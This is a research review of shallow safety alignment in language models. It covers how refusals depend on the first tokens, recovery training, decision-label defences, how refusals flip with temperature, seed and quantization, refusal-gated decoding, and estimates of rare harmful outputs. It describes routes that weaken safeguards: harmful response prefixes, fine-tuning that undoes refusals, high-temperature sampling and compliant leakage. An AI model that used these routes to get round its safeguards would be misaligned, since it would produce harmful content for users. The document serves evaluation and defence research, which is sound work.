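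In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the learning signal can be calculated from the gradient at the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the base model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.10, as in the example, the gradient has length √(0.9² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or 1.12. For a later token with probability 0.5, the length is between 0.5 and 0.71, depending on how the other half is spread. A typical late token therefore gives about half as much signal as the opening, and a long refusal has hundreds of such tokens.

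Predictability probably explains some of the concentration, but not why the divergence falls to almost nothing. The content of the training replies may matter more. Even a strong signal late in a refusal mostly teaches the model how to word the rest of the refusal. It gives the model no practice at breaking off a harmful answer, which is where Qi and colleagues found so little divergence.

### Is it the position itself?

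*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* offers a third explanation, based on token position. It argues that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on shorter chains of earlier text. They also influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. In this account, later tokens get a weaker signal, and safety training stops before it has fully changed the model's behaviour at those positions. The paper calls this *incomplete learning*.

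The evidence for this is indirect. The paper defines a gradient size for each position, but instead plots the number of tokens that the base model favours and the KL divergence, which falls from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. All three accounts predict a falling divergence. The argument from position should also apply to any training on text, yet pre-training teaches models to predict late tokens very well. A transformer, the kind of network these models use, passes every position through the same number of layers, so it is not obvious why a longer text should weaken the signal.

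Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position in the reverse situation, where further training was undoing the safeguards of Llama-2-7B-chat. The gradients were much larger on the first few tokens, which were also the tokens the model predicted worst. This suggests that the gradient depends on how wrong the model is about a token, and that the opening is where a harmful example differs most from what an aligned model predicts.

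Preference data may add to the imbalance. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models and DPO models on replies cut to their first half or less. These models did as well as models trained on the full replies, and sometimes better. If the start of a reply usually reveals which reply people preferred, a reward model can predict the preference while learning little from the ending. It could then score a reply as if the opening had settled whether it was harmful, even when the rest could still change that, a possibility Young also raises. But half a reply can be hundreds of tokens, so this can't explain why training's changes are concentrated in the first five or ten.

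### Practice at turning back

If the main gap is a lack of practice, training can supply some. Qi and colleagues made *safety recovery examples*, each with a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal that breaks in mid-sentence. The training objective is:

minimise α · E[−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(usual reply | harmless request)]

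They used 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep its original replies to harmless instructions. Because Llama-2's original training process isn't public, they applied this training to the finished chat model instead of training one from the start.

After the extra training, the model diverged much more sharply from the base model at later positions of harmful answers. The share of replies that ended up harmful fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when they began with 5 harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they began with 40. The model also became less dependent on its decoder. In a test that varied temperature, top-k and top-p, the success rate for getting a harmful reply fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

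General quality fell slightly. The model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That comparison measures helpfulness on ordinary instructions and is not designed to detect needless refusals. Further training on harmful data could still undo the safeguards.

Models seem to learn to recover mainly from situations like those in their training data. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes training them to return to a refusal from bad states anywhere in a reply. For each example, the method trains on whichever of 32 such states makes the model most strongly favour harmful text over a refusal. In tests on Llama-2-7B-chat where the harmful text could begin at any point, 22% of replies were harmful after training on harmful openings alone, compared with 3% after the new method. The two methods did about equally well when the harmful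 text came at the start of the reply.

Recovery examples of this kind teach the model only to refuse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained reasoning models to recover from wrongly refusing as well as from wrongly helping. Their method, RECAP, starts some of the model's reasoning with a passage written by another model. The passage leans towards helping with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there and earns a reward only if its final answer is right for the request. Training updates the weights using only the tokens the model itself wrote.

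The tests of RECAP used two distilled DeepSeek models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed starts, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 7.8%. The gains appeared even when the models wrote all their own reasoning, so they had learned more than how to deal with one kind of bad start. The models also kept their mathematical ability.

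### Putting the decision somewhere else

Another approach is to leave safety dependent mostly on the first few tokens, but protect those tokens during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to summarise conversations, a harmless task, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they changed the loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good as with ordinary fine-tuning.

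*ShallowDefend* (2026) adds a decision step before each reply, in which the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and then a label such as "comply" or "refuse". In the simpler of its two versions, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the label is right for the conversation and a reply follows it. No judge is needed, because the researchers built each training conversation from a request they already knew to be harmful or harmless. The reply is required because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

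The safety column is an average over five sets of harmful conversations, and the last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests in two tests.

| Model | Safe replies | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| with the new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| with format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
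| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| with the new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| with format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The training made both models much safer, but they also refused more than half of the harmless requests in one test. The paper calls this drawback modest, which seems an understatement for a model that people would use every day.

The researchers measured the KL curve on a reply from the original model that contains no assessment or decision. The curve peaks near a mark on the plot showing where the decision usually falls when the trained model writes its own reply. The curve therefore shows that the training's effect extends past the opening, but it can't show that the two models differ most while making a decision.

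Changing the decision directly gives better evidence. When the researchers fixed the label as "refuse", even the untrained versions gave a safe reply every time. When they fixed it as "comply", the untrained versions became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer. So the label affects the reply, but training also changed what comes after the label. Removing the label from the format did more damage than any other change they tried, and removing the assessment did much less. The trained models almost never switched from refusing to complying when the researchers varied the temperature and truncation settings.

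The protection still weakens after the decision. If harmful text follows a "refuse" label, the trained Llama model becomes gradually less safe as that text gets longer, and the trained Qwen model is soon little safer than the untrained one. *ShallowDefend* describes its defence as shallow by construction. The defence moves the critical tokens to a better position but doesn't make the rest of the reply much more resistant.

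### Does the objective have to change?

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, and that developers need to change the objective itself. The proposed change adds a penalty whenever the model fails to turn back after a harmful start. Beyond the harm horizon, if the base model turns back with probability p₀, the best model does so with probability:

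P(turn back) = σ( logit(p₀) + β )

Here logit(p₀) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)), σ converts log-odds back into a probability, and β is the strength of the penalty at that position. With p₀ = 0.01 and β = 5, the result is 60%, the same as the standard objective gave with λ = 5 when turning back could prevent the harm. The penalty matters most for replies whose harm is settled, or whose reward model treats it as settled.

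Young's objective also takes the harmful starts from a separate collection instead of waiting for the model to write them. This second change may be the more important one, because experiments suggest that it can be enough without a special penalty at each position. Qi and colleagues used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss and changed only the text before the refusal. Peng and colleagues kept an ordinary reward on the final answer and changed where some of the reasoning began.

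Whether this refutes Young depends partly on what counts as the objective. The formula includes an average over replies, so replacing the model's own replies with harmful starts changes the objective, and Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for training on such examples. But developers can still use ordinary losses to train behaviour beyond the first tokens if they change the examples. A few hundred examples with harmful starts made a large difference to Llama-2-7B-chat, though adding more of the usual examples probably won't help much.

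*ShallowDefend* is a less direct test because it changes the format of the reply as well as the training, but it does show that the harm horizon isn't fixed at the first few tokens. If a model writes an assessment before committing to an answer, the assessment can still affect the outcome, and an ordinary reward can train it. The same is true of RECAP, where the reward depends only on the final answer and the model can still correct a bad start to its reasoning.

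Training can reach only so far into a reply. Deep into a harmful answer, the base model may be very unlikely to turn back. If the probability is one in a million, β has to be about 13.8 to raise it to 50%, and a penalty that strong would push the model a long way from its base. Once a reply has given away all the dangerous details, a refusal at the end prevents nothing, so the harm is already settled and Young's theorem applies in full.

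## How often do refusals change with temperature and random seed?

A safety score is often based on one reply per prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' tests. A model that refuses a request in that reply might not refuse it at a higher temperature or in a second random draw. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator used for sampling, and changing it gives a new draw from the same probabilities. Researchers call it a decision flip when a model refuses a prompt under one seed or temperature and complies under another.

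### Twenty replies to each prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals changed in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and no truncation. The requests had no wording added to get round the models' safeguards. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

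Larsen gives each prompt a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = (replies with the most common label) / (all replies)

If the 20 replies split 15, 3 and 2, the SSI is 0.75. Larsen calls any prompt with an SSI below 0.8 unstable. The index measures consistency, so a model that complied all 20 times would score the maximum of 1. The flip rate is a cruder measure. It is the share of prompts whose replies don't all get the same label.

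With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, flip rates ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable. The flip rate also depends on the judge, since the same Llama 3.1 8B replies had a rate of 27.3% when Haiku labelled them and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B did.

Part of this comes from pooling four temperatures. The next table shows the share of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds at a fixed temperature, again with Haiku as the judge.

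| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 18.4% |

For every model, stability drops most between greedy decoding and T = 0.3, so even low-temperature sampling makes refusals considerably less stable.

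Many of these flips are mild. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average flip rate over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the prompts that flipped never got a fully compliant reply. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowers the rate to 17.8%.

To test how reliable a single reply is, Larsen also compared it with the majority label of all 20 replies to the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the 70B model as judge, the two matched for 92.5% of prompts. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five seeds, the match rate was 98.7% for greedy decoding and 90.3% at T = 1.0. The 92.5% is the average SSI under that judge, because a prompt's SSI is the chance that a randomly chosen reply carries the majority label. With Haiku as judge, the average SSI for the same model is 0.944, which would make the match rate 94.4%. Matching the majority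 is a lenient standard, because it treats a prompt with 11 refusals and 9 compliant replies as refused.

Compliance didn't rise with temperature. By Haiku's labels it was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%, and Larsen suggests that sampling at that temperature may produce less coherent text that doesn't engage with the request. The 3.0% figure looks doubtful, because it is half the average of about 6% that Haiku's labels imply for the four models over all temperatures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead reports a failure rate that rose steadily with temperature. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harmfulness at T = 0.7 than at T = 0 for all the Llama-based models, but no clear effect for the Mistral-based ones.

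### Changing the weights a little, or the temperature

Companies often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantization changes the weights slightly and temperature doesn't change them, so comparing the two shows which affects refusals more. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied both, testing nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 combinations of model, bit width and temperature.

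Harmful compliance stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models when they were compressed to 4 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest to begin with, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. At a temperature of 1.0, the flip rate in vulnerable models reached 53.0%, even where average compliance changed only modestly.

Prasad and Pal asked whether the two changes would make each other worse. Their index of compounding ran from −0.195 to +0.045, so the joint effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. A developer still can't assume that a compressed model is safe because it answers ordinary questions as well as before, an inference that *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns against.

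### How an average can stay still while replies flip

Suppose a model always refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and the other ten are borderline. At T = 1, it complies with probability 0.6 on five of them and 0.4 on the other five. If we treat each decision as a single choice, greedy decoding always complies with the first five and refuses the rest, so compliance is 5% and no prompt flips between complying and refusing. Sampling at T = 1 also gives 5% compliance on average, since 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 5. But five sampled replies to a borderline prompt all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). On average, about nine of the ten borderline prompts therefore flip, which raises the flip rate from zero to about 9% of all prompts.

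A model's average compliance rate depends on the mean of its compliance probabilities across prompts. Two sampled replies to a prompt with compliance probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so refusals are least stable when p is near 0.5. Greedy decoding in effect rounds each p to 0 or 1. With sampling, the model sometimes complies with prompts it would refuse under greedy decoding and sometimes refuses prompts it would otherwise comply with, and these changes can cancel out in the average.

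They may also not cancel out. If all ten borderline prompts had p = 0.6, moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 would cut compliance from 10% to 6%. A fall in compliance like the one Larsen reports could therefore happen without any loss of coherence.

Larsen's results are consistent with this. Within each model, the prompts it complied with more often were also less stable. Requests with obviously dangerous words, such as "bomb", were slightly more stable than others. Of 112 requests about copyrighted text, which Larsen identified by keyword, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm (Larsen doesn't say which judge was used for this breakdown). Models presumably get clearer training on self-harm than on how much of a song they may quote.

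*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures this more directly, though for questions with a fixed set of answers instead of refusals. One model's top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that changed under compression, depending on the method. A few answers changed even where the top answer's probability had been above 0.9.

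### Refusals at temperature 2

People who want varied stories or ideas sometimes sample at temperatures well above 1, where modern truncation rules keep the text readable. In 2023, researchers found that changing only the decoding settings could weaken open models' safeguards. Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) measured how many refusals remain at such high temperatures and then tried to preserve them.

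They tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with reasoning switched off, on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. For each model, they kept the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, with refusals judged by a majority vote of three other models. They then sampled ten replies to each of these prompts at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

At T = 2.0, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals, averaged over models and prompt sets. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one prompt set, and the highest was 97.9%, for Gemma-4-12B on another. Refusals look less reliable when counted by prompt. This table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of the ten sampled replies was a coherent non-refusal. The last column gives the share with refusal-gated decoding, a protection designed by Howard and colleagues.

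| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 2.0, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

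These shares are large, but smaller than they would be if every prompt were equally likely to fail. In that case, at the average failure rate for T = 2.0, roughly half of the prompts would fail at least once in ten draws. The failures must therefore cluster on some prompts, as the borderline account predicts.

The 91.9% covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. It therefore counts lost refusals but not refusals gained on prompts that greedy decoding answers, so it doesn't measure the change in the overall refusal rate. Gemma-4-E2B refused 96.0% of the harmful prompts in the JailbreakBench set under greedy decoding and 96.1% at T = 2.0. Its refusal rate rose from 83.5% to 85.1% on a second set and fell from 82.2% to 80.4% on the third. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would see almost no effect of temperature, although a fifth of the prompts that the model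 had refused got a non-refusal within ten tries.

Some of those non-refusals were improvements, because the models also refused harmless prompts. Judging from the counts, harmless prompts made up about 14% of the refused prompts for Gemma-4-E4B, the model with the highest figure in the table.

### Letting the greedy reply decide

Refusal-gated decoding uses the model's greedy reply to settle whether it refuses, and high-temperature sampling for everything else. It needs a list of refusal openings for each model. Howard and colleagues began with a standard list, added some by hand, and then searched each model's own refusals for more. They kept a new opening only if at least 98% of the replies that contained it were refusals. For each prompt, the procedure goes like this:

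1. The model processes the prompt once and keeps the intermediate results in memory, so that it needn't compute them again.
2. It starts a greedy reply. The software checks whether the text so far could still be one of the listed refusals. "I" passes because "I cannot" starts that way, while "Sure" fails.
3. If the text fails, the software discards it and samples a fresh reply to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
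4. If the text still passes when the reply ends or reaches its length limit, the user receives the greedy refusal.

Because step 3 throws the greedy text away, the replies to these prompts have exactly the same probabilities as under ordinary sampling.

The gate raised the share of refusals that survive at T = 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. Writing out the whole greedy reply before deciding works equally well but nearly doubles the median waiting time for prompts that the model answers. The gate adds only 2.2% to 4.3% to that time, because most helpful replies fail the check after one to three tokens. A variant that reads the model's internal state before the first token adds at most 0.5%.

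Most of the remaining losses come from refusals with unusual openings that aren't on the list. The gate let through 2.5% of Llama's greedy refusals and 20.3% of Qwen2.5's, but sampling usually still produced a refusal. Very few of the missed refusals began by agreeing to help. Most changed the subject, objected to the request or used refusal wording missing from the list.

The gate preserves needless refusals just as it preserves useful ones. At T = 2.0, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench under ordinary sampling but only 68.5% with the gate. The gate also doesn't help with a harmful prompt that the model answers under greedy decoding. A decoding rule like this can make a model's refusals nearly as stable as its greedy ones, but it can't improve the choice of which prompts to refuse. That choice still comes from the weights, because the gate's list describes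 only how refusals begin and contains no information about harm.

### Flips that sampling doesn't cause

At high temperatures a model may write gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer. With its standard truncation, Llama-3.1-8B produced gibberish in 99.97% of replies at T = 2.0, so Howard and colleagues gave it a different truncation rule. They used a separate detector to identify gibberish and counted it as neither a surviving refusal nor a non-refusal. Gibberish made up 7.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's replies in one group of prompts, so some of that model's lost refusals became gibberish rather than compliance.

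Checking replies for listed refusal phrases can greatly overstate how many harmful requests succeed when repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Every request drew at least one reply without a listed phrase, but when people read the replies, they found a real success for about 42% of the requests. Some of the others had drawn incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

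Keyword checks also miss refusals that sampling has reworded, so they can overstate how much safety erodes as temperature rises. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5's replies to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. As temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, the share of replies that opened with a listed refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but total refusals, as labelled by the judges, fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%.

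Language models used as judges also make errors. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies they both judged. On replies where they agreed, the flip rate for those two models was 17.5%, down from 26.8%. Larsen points out that this gap doesn't measure judge error alone, because dropping disputed replies also drops the truly borderline ones. Howard and colleagues' three-judge panel matched the majority view of three people on 45 of 50 replies. In all five mismatches, the panel labelled the reply a refusal and most of the people didn't, so the panel may undercount non-refusals.

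A judge model can also give the same text different labels. Haiku labelled Larsen's replies at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were sampled randomly too. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five greedy runs for 154 prompts, but Haiku gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

Hardware rounding differences account for some of the rest, because they can change even a greedy reply. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same reply in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar range, with 12% to 58% of greedy replies identical from run to run. Most of the differences didn't affect the refusal verdict, which changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled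 in the average. Larsen's flip rates of 4.9% to 12.0% at T = 0 are therefore best read as a baseline noise level, which the rates at higher temperatures exceed.

However, a failure at T = 0 isn't always noise. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at that setting, with 100 replies to each prompt. If a model's most probable reply to a prompt is harmful, the model will fail on that prompt every time, which raises the failure rate without adding any flips.

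### Which commercial models still let users set the temperature?

Anthropic limits Claude Fable 5.1's sampling settings in much the same way as Claude Opus 5's. Amazon's cloud documentation for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, either of which can be left unset, and no top-k. Other values of temperature or top-p return an error, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that users can't switch reasoning off or supply the opening words of the reply. The second restriction also rules out tests like Qi and colleagues' refusal-prefix experiments.

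OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* announces the same for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who asks for T = 0 there gets no error and may wrongly believe they are measuring refusals under greedy decoding.

OpenAI also restricted temperature before GPT-6. GPT-5 mini accepted only the default of 1, according to an error message that a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*.

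Google gives users more control. Its Japanese developer guide, *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models, but users can still change it. A code example in Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, also in Japanese, sets the temperature of Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0. Users can also fix the seed, though Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort to return the same reply.

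If a company fixes the temperature at 1.0, users can't raise it to 2.0, but testers also can't use greedy decoding, the setting at which Larsen found single replies most reliable. Testers then need several replies per prompt to learn much about a refusal. They also need to check whether the model or a separate classifier refused. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's interface marks those cases with their own stop reason. Counting them as the model's refusals would attribute the classifiers' decisions to the model's weights.

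## What can a single greedy answer hide?

A greedy test records one reply per prompt, and a refusal counts as a pass. The result is the same whether sampling would give users a harmful reply one time in three or one time in a billion.

Let q be the probability that one sampled reply to a given prompt is harmful. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, define a prompt's *hidden tail mass* as q if the greedy reply is safe and zero if it is harmful. If someone samples k replies independently, they are all safe with probability (1 − q)^k, so:

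P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

In the earlier example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.08. If every reply that starts with "Sure" is harmful and no other reply is, q is 0.08 and ten samples have a 57% chance of including at least one harmful reply. If q is 0.0001, that chance is only 0.1% for ten samples but about 63% for 10,000. The greedy reply is a refusal in both cases.

The value of q depends on the decoder. In the example, q is zero when top-p is 0.9, but 0.21 when the temperature is 2.

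The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If failures cluster on a few prompts, as they did in Howard and colleagues' tests, using the average q across many prompts overstates how many of them will fail.

Even one sample per prompt reveals more than a greedy reply. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a safe greedy reply but a 0.08 chance (q) that a sampled reply is harmful. Greedy decoding produces no harmful replies, while sampling once per prompt produces about 80. Joshi and colleagues plot greedy decoding as k = 1, which blurs this difference.

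### The deterministic illusion index

To compare models, Joshi and colleagues use two rates over a set of harmful prompts. R_greedy is the share of prompts with a harmful greedy reply, and R_k is the share with at least one harmful reply in k samples. Their *deterministic illusion index* is the fraction of the k-sample risk that a greedy test misses:

I(k) = (R_k − R_greedy) / (R_k + δ)

Here δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index is 0 when the two rates are equal and close to 1 when a greedy test misses almost all the risk.

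Joshi and colleagues give figures for seven models with eight samples per prompt, but say these come from simulations. The figures therefore illustrate the index but are not reliable as measured failure rates.

| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
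| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

Joshi and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that more capable models hide more risk. In the last five rows, the hidden risk stays at 25 to 27 points while the total risk falls from 55% to 28%. The index rises because fewer greedy replies are harmful. A model with no harmful greedy replies would score close to 1 even if sampling produced a harmful reply for only one prompt in 10,000, so the index means little without R_k.

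They also describe a prompt, chosen as an illustration, whose greedy reply was safe. Three of its 16 sampled replies were harmful, which suggests a q of about 0.19. At that rate, another 16 samples would include at least one harmful reply more than 95% of the time.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a much larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. For each request, they compared one greedy reply with 10,000 replies sampled at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

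| Model | Greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The four larger models look almost equally safe under greedy decoding but differ widely under sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score, but under sampling Llama gave harmful replies to about 30 more requests than Qwen.

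Another language model judged the replies, and with so many samples, its small errors also add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even if every reply were safe. If the judge errs equally often on every request, its error rate on Olmo's replies can't be much above one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have flagged more than the observed 17.9% of requests. The same error rate couldn't explain Llama's 74.0%, though the judge might make more mistakes on Llama's style of reply.

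A greedy reply also reveals little about how the model would respond if the same request were worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated q by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 in the worst of the 25 versions.

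### Training that leaves the greedy answer alone

Further training can greatly change how likely a model is to refuse a request without changing its greedy reply. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and otherwise complies, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal to 0.51. Refusal is still the top choice, so a greedy test gives the same result before and after. But when replies are sampled, the model now complies 49% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance of at least one compliant reply in ten rises from 40% to 99.9%.

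*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 conference paper, found this pattern in models protected by Booster, a method applied during alignment training. Booster is meant to keep a model safe if someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data. After such fine-tuning, the protected models still looked safe under greedy decoding but not under sampling. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones without changing which token ranked first. The paper calls this *compliant leakage*.

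Booster does not address the leakage because its penalty applies to one token and one training step at a time, while the probability is lost over many steps. The proposed remedy trains directly against the leakage throughout the harmful fine-tuning, and it consistently reduced harmful replies under sampling. It works during the later fine-tuning, so unlike Booster it is not a one-time step for the developer.

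Not every defence has this weakness. *Representation Noising* (2024), which also protects models against harmful fine-tuning, reports very little difference between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. The defence also made the tokens of harmful replies much less probable than in the base model. However, nucleus sampling cuts off the least probable tokens, so it is a weak test for a very small q.

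*ShallowDefend* is another counterexample. The researchers drew 12 replies to each of 104 harmful requests across a range of sampling settings. Changes from refusing to complying made up at most 0.2% of the trained models' replies. In one version, 20% to 30% of the decisions changed, but only between refusing and steering the user towards something safe. These results rule out a leak as large as the one from 0.95 to 0.51. Twelve replies could easily miss rare failures, though, since a request with a q of 0.01 would get 12 safe replies in a row 89% of the time.

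### Estimating q with fewer samples

If q is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples will probably include no harmful replies at all. Angell and colleagues get round this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample from that version, and then correct for how much more often it produces each reply:

estimate of q = (1/k) Σ_i [ P_original(y_i) / P_altered(y_i) ] · harmful(y_i)

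Here y_i is the i-th sampled reply, and harmful(y_i) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model produces one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model produces it once in five. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered model, the reply appears about 100 times, so its weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate.

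The correction works only if the altered model can write every harmful reply that the original can. Even then, it works poorly if the two models differ too much, because a few replies with huge weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues can keep the models close by mixing the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the best combination using a tenth of the requests.

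The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, and saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. But the comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

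### Rare prompts under greedy decoding

A model can also fail rarely because only a few prompts trigger the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) kept decoding greedy, generated random prompts, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The tokens they tested were the top choice for between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion.

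The experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers, so that the true probabilities could be found by running about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could make only 65,536 model calls. Two of the four methods used importance sampling, this time searching for prompts that favour the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary prompts.

The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the vector h for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt, which turns 65,536 examples into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these artificial examples in which the chosen token ranks first.

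Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The fourth method, fitting a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for prompts. If a model scrambled its input with a secure code, nobody could find a prompt that produced a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate how often a random prompt would produce it.

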